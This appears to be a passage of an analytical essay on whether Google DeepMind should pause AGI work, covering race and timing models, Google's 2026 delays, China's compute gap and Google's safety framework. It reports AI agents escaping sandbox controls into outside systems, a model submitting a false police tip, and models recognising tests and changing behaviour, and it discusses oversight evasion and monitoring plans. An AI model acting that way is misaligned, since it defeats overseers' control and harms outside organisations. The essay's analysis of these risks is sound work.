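The philosopher Nick Bostrom spent much of his career warning about extinction, so his 2026 paper surprised people who knew his work. Stuart Russell had compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks it is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, because everyone alive is going to die anyway.

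His first calculation assumes that the average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, people could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would therefore raise life expectancy at any risk of extinction below 97%, since even a 3% chance of living 1,400 years averages out to 42 years.

That figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%. The 97% is also only the point at which building superintelligence no longer raises average life expectancy. Few people would risk their lives on those terms, and Bostrom goes on to models that allow for more caution.

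His next model calculates when to launch. The longer people wait, the safer AI becomes, but more of them die in the meantime. If safety work cuts the risk by a fifth each year, then under his formula it is best to launch immediately when the starting risk is 5%, and to wait a little over three years when it is 20%. Waiting is best only if the starting risk is above about 10%.

This looks much less favorable to delay than the earlier illustration, in which a fall from 5% to 4% easily justified waiting a year. Much of the difference comes from Bostrom's simplifying assumption that one person in 40 dies every year, which he uses to give people an average of 40 more years. In a world of 8 billion, that would be 200 million deaths a year, over three times as many as his own figure of 170,000 a day implies. The assumption therefore overstates how many people would die during a short delay. With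 the actual death rate, under the same formula, some delay is best whenever the risk is above about 3%, and the best wait at 20% is about eight years.

Bostrom also finds that caring less about the distant future usually favours waiting, because it shrinks the value of those extra centuries. Hurrying makes more sense if life after AGI would be much better as well as longer. The old, the sick and the poor have more reason to hurry than people who are young and comfortable.

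His most useful result is that a pause of a few months or years would improve safety more just after AGI becomes possible than it would earlier. He expects safety research to go fastest at that point, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is close to the careful, collaborative final stage that Hassabis has wanted for years.

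Christiano wants the pause now. He worries that laboratories can't protect their secrets. If they raced ahead and stopped at the last moment, a rival could steal the models or methods and continue the work. Bostrom's plan works only if developers can still stop at that point. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as by moving the work into secret military projects, and says his analysis does not support any particular policy.

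The mathematician Olle Häggström finds that disclaimer too convenient. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, although Bostrom's earlier work argued for caring about the far future. Häggström also doubts that people share the preferences the model assumes. He thinks the average person would probably refuse, rudely, to accept a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He cites no survey for this, but anyone who wants to take that gamble on other people's behalf ought to find out whether they would accept it.

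A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* predicted that people would remember the surgery metaphor and forget the assumptions. Bostrom answered that he does not hold this view of ethics all things considered, but treats it as one part of a more complicated view and thinks it is worth working out what each part implies. That is a fair defence, but it means nobody can cite the 97% as Bostrom's opinion of how much risk to take.

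An earlier model, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), reached a more modest conclusion. It weighs the danger of AI against the other catastrophes that might strike while people wait, and finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be rational to accept. Binder also noted that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger risks than would be good for humanity. The heads of AI companies stand to gain wealth and fame in addition to the years of life that everyone else could gain.

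### The evidence since April 2026

In April 2026 Hassabis described loss of control as a worry about systems a year or two away. Within six months, AI agents had broken into the computers of several real organisations, as listed in *谷歌首席科学家警告：AI智能体攻击事件是“早期预警信号”* (Liu, 2026). In July, OpenAI disclosed that agents in a cybersecurity test had got past the controls that kept them off the internet and entered parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they accessed a limited amount of private data. The same month, Anthropic searched its records of past tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems.

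On 10 October Anthropic disclosed a stranger incident. It had asked a Claude model to carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions ruled out some actions but did not mention filling in forms. The model came across a page where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved murders, and submitted a false tip, which a spam filter caught.

Four days later, at the summit in Dublin, Hassabis called the year's hacks by AI agents "early warning shots" of bigger incidents. He said today's systems were not yet powerful enough to cause major damage, according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). He wanted the industry to borrow safety practices from nuclear technology and biology, and said a lot of work remained.

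He was probably right about both the weakness of today's systems and the warning. The 2026 International AI Safety Report also concluded that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control, as Axios noted. Nothing in these incidents suggests that a model was seeking power. The false tip looks like a model mishandling an instruction its makers had written carelessly, and the break-ins happened in or around tests of hacking ability. But the barriers failed, and if a much stronger system did have dangerous aims, its makers would be relying on barriers of the same kind. The incidents are therefore a reason to raise one's estimate of the risk somewhat. The expert panel's forecasts do not reflect the incidents because the panel finished answering on 10 June.

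The incidents also bear on how much a delay would help. Engineers can repair a leaky test environment or a vague instruction in weeks or months, now that they know where to look. Other problems may take longer. Christiano said in one of his Toronto lectures that AI systems can recognise tests and change their behaviour in response (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If so, a year of passing tests might reassure people without making them much safer. Christiano also told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

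Christiano's case for stopping now rests on weak security at the AI companies. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. Constantin reports that fixing this would take at least several months, and possibly six to 12. If Hassabis is right that AGI is two to three years away, a six-to-12-month repair would take up between a sixth and half of the remaining time.

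## Whether restraint by one company would slow the race

Extra time for safety work helps only if AGI arrives later. Hassabis thinks Google could not delay AGI by stopping alone, because its rivals would carry on. They almost certainly would, but they might slow down or take fewer risks. His conclusion that stopping would not improve safety assumes they would do neither.

### A model of the race

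In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled how much safety competing teams would give up to finish first. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level, s, is the probability that its AI works safely; otherwise the AI causes a disaster.

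A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an e of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an e of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill counts compared with recklessness. By dropping every precaution, a team gains the equivalent of the full gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams when µ is 1, but only a fifth of that gap when µ is 5.

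Suppose that n teams are racing and nobody knows how capable any of them is. They all choose the same safety level, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Beating a rival instead of losing to it is worth s × e, so the gain is ε × s × e/µ. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

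s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose total safety. When µ and e are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 in a two-team race and 0.2 in a five-team race. The chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With µ at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

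| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The percentages describe imaginary teams and are not forecasts, so only the direction in which they change matters. More enmity between teams always raises the danger, and more teams usually do. Knowing where the teams stand raises it too, because a team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind is tempted to cut corners.

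Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real researchers were close to total ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. They no longer are. Companies keep some of their best models private, but independent firms test and rank everything the companies release, so the last column is now the most realistic.

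In that version of the model, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e. The effect of quitting therefore depends on a team's place. Suppose Google were second, 0.2 behind the leader, and the third team were 0.5 behind the leader. At full enmity, if Google quit, the leader's safety level would rise from 0.2 to 0.5 and the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 50%. If Google were fourth, quitting would change nothing. If it were first, quitting could raise or lower the danger, depending on how far the second team was ahead of the third.

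A company can also stay in the race and refuse to compromise on safety. Armstrong and colleagues did not examine a team that commits to total safety in advance, but their assumptions allow the calculation. If two teams are at full enmity, with µ at 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, and one commits to a safety level of 1, the other does best by choosing about 0.82 instead of the 0.5 it would otherwise have chosen. The 0.82 team is now more likely to win, so it has more to lose from a disaster and less need to take risks. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%. The fully safe team also benefits, because although it wins only a third of the time, its AI is always safe when it does.

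This is the best theoretical argument that one company's restraint can be useful. But the argument holds only if the rival believes the commitment, and it is much weaker when several reckless teams are also racing one another.

The model treats safety work only as something that slows a company down, although a company may need some of it to make a product that customers can use. It also assumes that safety research doesn't improve over time and that one team wins outright. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* disputes the idea of a single finish line and a single winner. If several companies reach AGI within months of one another, the least careful of them may matter more than the first.

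### When it pays to be careful

A simpler way to examine restraint is to imagine two developers who each choose between being careful and racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In an assurance game, each would rather be careful as long as the other is careful too. The numbers below show how much one developer likes each outcome:

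| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 4 | 4 |
| It races while the rival is careful | 5 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It is careful while the rival races | 1 | 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game differ only in how much a developer values racing ahead of a careful rival. In the prisoner's dilemma that is the outcome it most wants, but in the assurance game it would rather both took care, perhaps because it fears what it might build in a hurry.

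Let p be the probability that the rival is careful. In the assurance game, being careful is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) on average, or 1 + 3p. Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Care is better when

1 + 3p > 2 + p, so p > 1/2

In the prisoner's dilemma, if p is the chance that the other company is careful, racing has an expected value of 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. That is always one more than the 1 + 3p from being careful, so racing is the better choice however much a company trusts its rival, and only an outside penalty for racing would change that.

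A developer who sincerely offers to pause if the others do is in an assurance game, where each player does best by cooperating as long as everyone else cooperates. When Hassabis said at Davos that he would support a pause if everyone joined, he was in effect saying that he would rather all developers be careful than win the race. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same promise would be worthless, because he would do better to break it as soon as the others had stopped. A well-designed conditional pause also protects each developer from being careful alone, since nobody has to stop until everybody does, but it still needs a way to detect anyone who secretly starts again.

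The threshold of one half depends on the payoffs chosen. If a developer thinks being careful alone would be disastrous, and scores it −5 instead of 1, it needs to be 87.5% sure that its rival will be careful too. Having more rivals also makes it harder to be confident that all of them will be careful. If there are six, each deciding independently, and any one could spoil the pause by racing, each must be about 89% likely to be careful for the chance that all six are careful to reach one half. So Hassabis can want a pause and still be right not to start one unless he has good reason to expect the others to join.

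But his conclusion also depends on the two lowest numbers in the table, because he has to think being left behind is worse than both sides racing. If a race between two reckless developers were instead the worst outcome, worth 1, and being careful while the other races were worth 2, then in the assurance game being careful would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Someone would rank the outcomes this way if he thought an extra competitor added more danger than his own defeat would. Hassabis evidently doesn't, since he believes a careful builder at the front makes AGI safer.

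### Google's delays in 2026

Google came close to testing his premise by accident. Late in 2025, its Gemini 3 model outperformed all its rivals. In May 2026, Google presented a successor, Gemini 3.5 Pro, and promised to release it in June. It missed that deadline and another in mid-July, and the model was still unreleased in August.

Google had not slowed down out of caution. Bloomberg reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was delayed partly because of its coding performance (Southern, *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports*, 2026). Engineers at the laboratory gave a similar account in Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026). One said that in the summer of 2025 Google was focused on protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while its rivals moved ahead on coding and agents.

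Google was also losing researchers to rivals. In the same week of June, John Jumper moved to Anthropic and Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, went to OpenAI. Two other AlphaFold veterans, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also joined Anthropic. Google's shares fell 4% on the August day when it announced Jeff Dean's departure and Hassabis's change of role, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026).

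While Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that significantly advanced the state of the art, Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* reported. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 then came out while Gemini users were still hoping for a frontier model from Google, according to TechRadar's *‘I also want to feel the frontier’*. OpenAI's brief training pause that summer was unrelated to Google's troubles.

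Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that by August Google's strongest released model ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories. Google unveiled Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*), but gave no timeline for a public release (The Express Tribune, 2026, *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays*).

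This is good evidence for the narrow claim that the frontier keeps moving when Google falls behind. It also shows how a company that stops could strengthen the others, since some of the people who built Google's best systems left for its closest competitors. Staff told Nolan that people left partly because they were frustrated at being behind, and partly to join companies whose shares might soon make them rich. A voluntary halt would give ambitious researchers both reasons to leave.

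It is much weaker evidence about what a deliberate halt would do, because Google never stopped trying. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time, and the company said it had begun training Gemini 4 before releasing Gemini 3.5 Pro. Its rivals knew it would be back, with its own chips and more money than almost anyone, so they had every reason to use the opening.

People would also learn more from an announced halt than from a late product. In 2026, rivals learned only that Google was having trouble with coding. If Google said it had stopped because its next model might be too dangerous to build, staff at other laboratories could ask their bosses why they were carrying on. Legislators would have a serious warning from a company that was losing money by giving it. In the assurance game, rivals would have better grounds to believe that Google was careful, which could push p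 above the threshold for some of them.

Google's engineers spent the summer trying to catch up. During a halt for safety, they could instead have studied how to control the models they already had, and published what they learned for everyone else to use.

Even so, a halt might not work. If Google had halted, OpenAI and Anthropic might simply have taken its customers. But no leading developer has yet announced a long halt and invited the others to join, so the events of summer 2026 don't show how the others would respond.

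### When one company sets the pace

The clearer examples are of a single company speeding everyone up. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Google feared for its search business and declared a "code red", an internal emergency. The merger that put Hassabis in charge of Gemini followed in 2023. In late 2025, Gemini 3's scores and fast-growing audience led OpenAI to declare a code red of its own, as Nolan recounts.

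Hassabis's career is therefore evidence that a single company can affect the pace of the race. His laboratory and OpenAI each sped up in response to the other. If Google had stayed out of the chatbot business, OpenAI would still have had other competitors, but it would not have had that emergency in 2025.

Slowing down may not spread between companies as easily as speeding up. A company has to respond to a rival's better product or it will lose customers. If the rival slows down instead, the company can slow down too, but it doesn't have to, and it may prefer to build up its lead. The reduced pressure still helps, especially if the company's chief executive already wants more time and has to justify it to investors.

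Google's decision to hold back its chatbots in 2022 probably postponed the chatbot race a little, but only until another company was ready to start it. In general, when a leading company stops, it directly delays the frontier by no more than its lead over the next developer, so a company three months ahead can add at most three months. A company that is behind causes no direct delay by stopping, and any benefit has to come from reducing the pressure on others or setting an example.

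By this test, Hassabis's premise was stronger in August 2026 than it had been the previous winter. When Gemini 3 was in front, Google could have briefly held the frontier still by withholding the model. By August, five or six developers were ahead of Google, so it could no longer do this. In the race model, too, one team's exit matters less when there are more teams. At full enmity, with µ at 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, removing one of seven teams lowers the chance of disaster only from 86% to 83%. If one of two teams leaves, the other has no competitor and can be as careful as it likes.

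So it matters whether other companies could take Google's place. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. Several of the projects dismissed safety concerns. But most people who would like to build AGI cannot afford a frontier model, and the few companies that can are mostly American.

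### How far behind China is

If all the American companies halted, the race would lose most of its leading competitors at once. Hassabis doubts that even this would help unless the rest of the world joined in, and in January 2026 he estimated that the best Chinese companies were only about six months behind.

The models of late 2026 broadly support his estimate of the gap. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, came close to the frontier, and by August at least one Chinese laboratory had a stronger model on the market than Google did. These models show what Chinese engineers can do now, but how far they could go on their own depends partly on computing power, where the gap is far wider.

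In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published an estimate for one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes the method. Researchers used satellite images to count the cooling units on and around the buildings. From the units' size and number, they worked out how much heat the equipment could remove, and so how much power the computers could use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a total capacity of 286 megawatts. Three seemed to be running, because the images showed signs of moving fans and water vapour.

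The researchers then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that Horinger held about 113,000 working chips, with the combined computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a common unit for comparing AI hardware. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times the central estimate and about eight times the top of the range. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

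Epoch AI found only two other sites in China that were likely to match or slightly exceed this one. The country's chip supply also looks weak. Somala and Bye (2026) report in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei makes fewer and weaker AI chips than Nvidia, so the total computing power it produces is roughly 25 times smaller. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030, mainly because American export controls limit the equipment it can buy.

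Chinese companies can be only six months behind in models while being 14 or 25 times behind in hardware, because developers who follow can copy published methods and avoid other people's dead ends. This takes much less computing power than developing the methods first. They would lose that advantage if the leaders stopped. Chinese companies might match today's American models within six months and then advance more slowly, with fewer chips and nobody to learn from. An American halt would therefore probably delay AGI by more than six months, though nobody can say by how much.

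Even a short delay of this kind could be worthwhile. Assuming, as before, that a year's delay means 30 million more deaths, a six-month delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.19 percentage points to be worthwhile. But this calculation ignores who finishes first. An American who fears a Chinese victory as much as a disaster (an enmity of 1) would see little point in a safer race if China won it.

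The hardware gap also depends on US export policy. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China for a 25% fee. Such sales could help Chinese developers catch up more than a pause at any one American company would. The theft of American methods, which Christiano fears, could close the gap in ideas even faster.

### Whether there is a race with China

Some scholars doubt that China is racing to AGI at all. In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that the race to AGI is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it. They found that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent. The government mainly wanted businesses to adopt AI to grow the economy, and there was no sign of a giant state project to build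 AGI.

One of his co-authors gave more evidence in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* in 2026. China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The country's latest five-year plan mentions general AI only to say that China will explore its "development paths". Beijing has not gathered the nation's computing power in one place, as a state-led attempt to build AGI would probably require. Chinese companies also spend far less than American ones. Zhipu AI, which says it wants to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

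Some Americans have used the race with China to argue for public funding and against regulation. In 2017 Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests said it would let China take the lead.

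Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story a "dangerous fiction" because it could come true. The assurance game shows how this could happen. If American leaders keep hearing that China is racing, they will put the chance of Chinese restraint below one half and decide to race. Chinese leaders will see this and draw the same conclusion. Both governments would be acting sensibly on their beliefs, although each might have preferred to be careful. A participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai described an early version of this, saying that the Trump administration had made life much harder for people in China who wanted safety rules by declaring a race for global dominance in the first line of its new AI plan.

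Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not yet seem to be racing, at least in public, and warn that it may feel compelled to start. They also point out that a government determined to win would be unlikely to keep loosening its controls on chip sales. Two of them had already questioned whether a race was under way in an earlier paper, *Against racing to AGI* (2025), so the two papers are not independent.

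Boris Babic and Brian Wong, philosophers at the University of Hong Kong, think the two countries are already in an assurance game, which they call a stag hunt after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. Only one side can win the prize in a race, but many people can use the same AI model, and anyone can download those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Babic and Wong (2026) argue in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* that both countries would gain from trade and from avoiding dangerous mistakes. Their argument is convincing for ordinary commercial AI, but less convincing for a superintelligence that could give its owner lasting military control. Such control could not be shared, and a government that wanted it badly enough would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

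The historian Niall Ferguson thinks both races are real. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) describes one between a handful of companies and another between two superpowers, both constrained only by money and physical limits. The leaders of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have talked of pursuing AGI, regardless of the state's plans. A government can also change its priorities before it can publish a new five-year plan, and it would have good reason to keep a serious AGI project secret.

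Hassabis's argument depends less on China's intentions than on its companies' abilities. If the Americans stopped, a laboratory in Hangzhou that just wants to sell a better product could still reach AGI, even if nobody in Beijing had decided to win a race. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence is therefore consistent with the claim that someone else would build it, but it suggests that this developer would be slower and less determined than American companies tend to say, and perhaps more willing to stop.

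Some people think the danger of losing control is itself a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build up a healthy lead over China so that it could "cash in" part of it on safety work at the critical moment. The race model partly supports his argument, because in it a leader with a bigger lead takes fewer risks. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might attack before it let a rival get so far ahead, and that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home. They also doubt that the Trump administration would use its lead for safety work, because it has shown little interest in the problem.

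Several American companies share the lead over China, and each is trying to outrun the others. If OpenAI, Anthropic or Google spent six months on safety, China might only draw level, but the other American laboratories would be half a year ahead. The rivals who most limit Google's freedom to slow down are therefore in California. They include Amodei, who told Hassabis at Davos that the two of them could work it out.

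## Whether Google DeepMind's own safeguards match its warnings

If Google slowed down, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably gain the most. Hassabis's case for staying at the front therefore holds only if Google is more careful than they are, or makes them more careful. His sincerity doesn't establish either, because Google owns the laboratory and can overrule him. The limits Google has accepted, and what it did when they became inconvenient, are better evidence.

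### The attempts to bind Google

Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the sale of DeepMind. He wanted Google's money and computers without losing control of what his company might build. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, the two sides signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, a contract that put any AGI DeepMind created under the control of an ethics board. One of Hodson's sources said the contract gave DeepMind solid legal backing, and another said all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to discuss the details, but said ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days".

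Few founders get such terms from a buyer. But as Hodson describes it, the board's power covered only AGI, so it would not apply to a system like Gemini, which falls short of AGI but can still be dangerous. Somebody would also have to decide when AGI had arrived before the board could use that power.

Outside oversight also caused trouble early on, as in the safety board meeting with Musk and Hoffman. Overseers need to know what a laboratory is doing, and in a small field the people who understand its work may want to compete with it.

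DeepMind had another outside panel that could review how its health business handled sensitive patient records. In November 2018 Google set up its own health division and moved DeepMind's health team into it, and the panel ended. Its members had no power to keep DeepMind in charge of the records.

Hassabis and his colleagues also campaigned to change DeepMind's legal position inside Google, an effort Mallaby calls Project Mario. They did not think a single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). The effort took years, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. Google called off the talks in April 2021. DeepMind's work would instead go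 before an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives.

DeepMind had little to bargain with. It lost £282 million in 2017, Hodson reported, and Google covered such losses. Its main strength was that its staff felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google and might have left with him. But he needed enormous computing power to pursue AGI, and few other companies could have supplied it.

Google has since integrated the laboratory more closely into the company. When Hassabis became chair in August 2026, Google did not appoint another chief executive of Google DeepMind. Three engineers told Fortune that the laboratory was losing some of its independence and that power was moving from London to California. A Google spokesperson said only that Hassabis was taking on an expanded role in science and long-term strategy.

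The public does not know whether the 2014 agreement still has any force. This matters more than it did because the agreement was meant to cover only AGI, which Hassabis now expects within two to three years.

### The weapons pledge

Hassabis said in 2015 that the terms of the sale also ruled out military uses of DeepMind's technology. Google made a wider promise in 2018, after an outcry over Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense. It let the contract lapse and drew up AI principles, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) reported that the principles listed four "applications we will not pursue": weapons, surveillance, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and uses that would breach international law or human rights.

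Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. EPIC, a privacy group, called the replacement vague. When reporters asked for comment, Google pointed them to a blog post co-written by Hassabis, which said that "democracies should lead in AI development" (Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*).

Hassabis defended the change that month in Paris. "Our values and our intent has not changed," he said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He argued that circumstances had changed, with capable models now available from many companies, including Chinese ones, and Western democratic values under threat. He thought Google was "duty bound" to help where it was "uniquely suited", for example in defending against cyberattacks and biological attacks. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, but noted that some countries were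 building them.

These reasons are in tension. If AI models have become a commodity, armies can buy them elsewhere and do not need Google's, but if Google is uniquely suited to help, its refusal would have denied them something important. His example is also weak support for dropping the pledge, because the 2018 principles already allowed Google to work with the military on cybersecurity.

Hassabis told Axios that Google had "the right committees" and the right senior people to weigh such decisions. If Google later signed the unrestricted military contract that Alex Turner described, those committees either approved a deal allowing autonomous weapons, which Hassabis opposes, or could not prevent it.

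The Maven protest shows that staff can win a concession from Google. But Google alone decided when circumstances had changed enough to withdraw that concession, and it could revise a promise about AGI in the same way.

### What the Frontier Safety Framework requires

Google's main written safeguard against catastrophe is a set of rules for testing and releasing its most capable models. The company first published them in May 2024, and the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1 (2026), is dated 17 April.

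The framework depends on thresholds that Google calls critical capability levels. To set one, its staff work out how a model could contribute to severe harm, then identify the minimum abilities the model would need. A model that reaches the threshold could be dangerous unless Google adds safeguards. Google also recommends how well a developer should protect such a model from theft, using a 1-to-5 scale from the research organisation RAND, to which Google has added a level 2+.

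| Threshold | What the model can do | Security level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Help people with low or medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | 2+ |
| Cyber | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | Systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe expected harm | 2+ |
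| AI research, acceleration | Make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 |
| AI research, automation | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 |

Version 3.1 added lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. A model reaches the level for loss of control when its situational awareness and ability to evade basic oversight are strong enough that, without extra safeguards, Google cannot rule out its "significantly undermining human control".

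Suppose a new Gemini model is becoming good at hacking. Google tests it before its first release, and results close to the cyber threshold trigger an alert. Staff then study how close the model is and plan a response. If it reaches the threshold, they add safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring how people use it, and test whether they hold. They must also write a safety case, a checkable argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google may release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" agrees. Gemini 3.1 Pro triggered the hacking alert but did not reach the threshold, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

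The framework can therefore stop a release on paper, but in practice much depends on who makes the decision, and Google does not name the person or committee. Its one-paragraph governance section states that responsibilities are "clearly defined" without saying whose they are. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the new thresholds and the higher security standard, but calls the governance section thin and finds little accountability to anyone outside the company.

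The people who decide also have a lot of room for judgement. When they assess the risk of misuse, they may consider what other companies have released. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if a rival's model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards. This rule relies on the replaceability argument, which is reasonable for a single release because holding back a well-guarded model does little good when a badly guarded one is already on sale. But if several companies follow the same rule, the least careful one can set the standard for all of them.

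The rules are looser still for work inside Google. A model that reaches a misuse threshold needs safeguards against misuse only when Google releases it to outsiders. A model that reaches an AI research threshold or the loss-of-control threshold also needs safeguards for risky internal uses, such as automating AI research. Google can keep training a model without these safeguards if it has adequate protection against theft, but it may judge that protection by what other companies do.

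The 2024 version went further, saying that if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Google would pause deployment or development, or take other steps to reduce the risk. That last option allowed Google to continue without pausing. Version 3.1 has no equivalent promise, and reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concluded that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier commitment to pause.

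Google argues in its framework that some safeguards are much less useful to society unless the whole industry adopts them. It also calls the science of risk assessment young and says it wants to balance safety with innovation. The first point is consistent with what Hassabis says about pausing alone. But it is less convincing for a threshold than for a general pause, because a company whose model reaches a threshold has evidence that this particular model is dangerous. If Google would continue even then because others might, the framework does little to change what Google does.

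### The safety paper of April 2025

In April 2025, Google DeepMind set out its technical plans in a 145-page paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Its authors include Turner and Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder. The nonprofits quoted this paper against Google in their lawsuit.

The paper divides the dangers into four kinds:

- Misuse, when a person deliberately uses AI to do harm.
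- Misalignment, when an AI system knowingly does something its developers did not intend.
- Mistakes, when an AI system causes harm without realising it. One that runs a power grid might overload a line because it does not know the line needs repair.
- Structural risks, when harm comes from the way many people, organisations or AI systems interact, and no single one of them could have prevented it by behaving differently.

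Real incidents can be hard to classify. The false murder tip that a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police in 2026 was probably a mistake in this sense. The OpenAI model's escape from its sandbox, apparently to follow an instruction, was closer to misalignment.

Legg, Turner and their colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They propose to counter misuse by finding dangerous abilities early, restricting who can use them and guarding the model against theft. To counter misalignment, they propose to train the model properly, partly by using AI to help people judge work too complicated for them to check alone. In case that fails, they would also treat the model like an employee who might be disloyal, limiting what it can reach and watching what it does.

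The second line of defence is useful because it does not depend on the first having worked. But Google would need to know how well the monitoring performs against a model much more capable than today's, and no one has such a model to test. The paper is, by its own description, a research programme with many open problems.

Google DeepMind's paper says much less about structural risks, such as the race to build AGI. Hassabis says competition denies researchers the time they need, so the plan leaves out the problem that worries him most. It is reasonable to leave that problem to others, since engineers cannot end a race by improving a model. But the paper has no fallback if the race leaves no time for the research.

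### What Google published about Gemini

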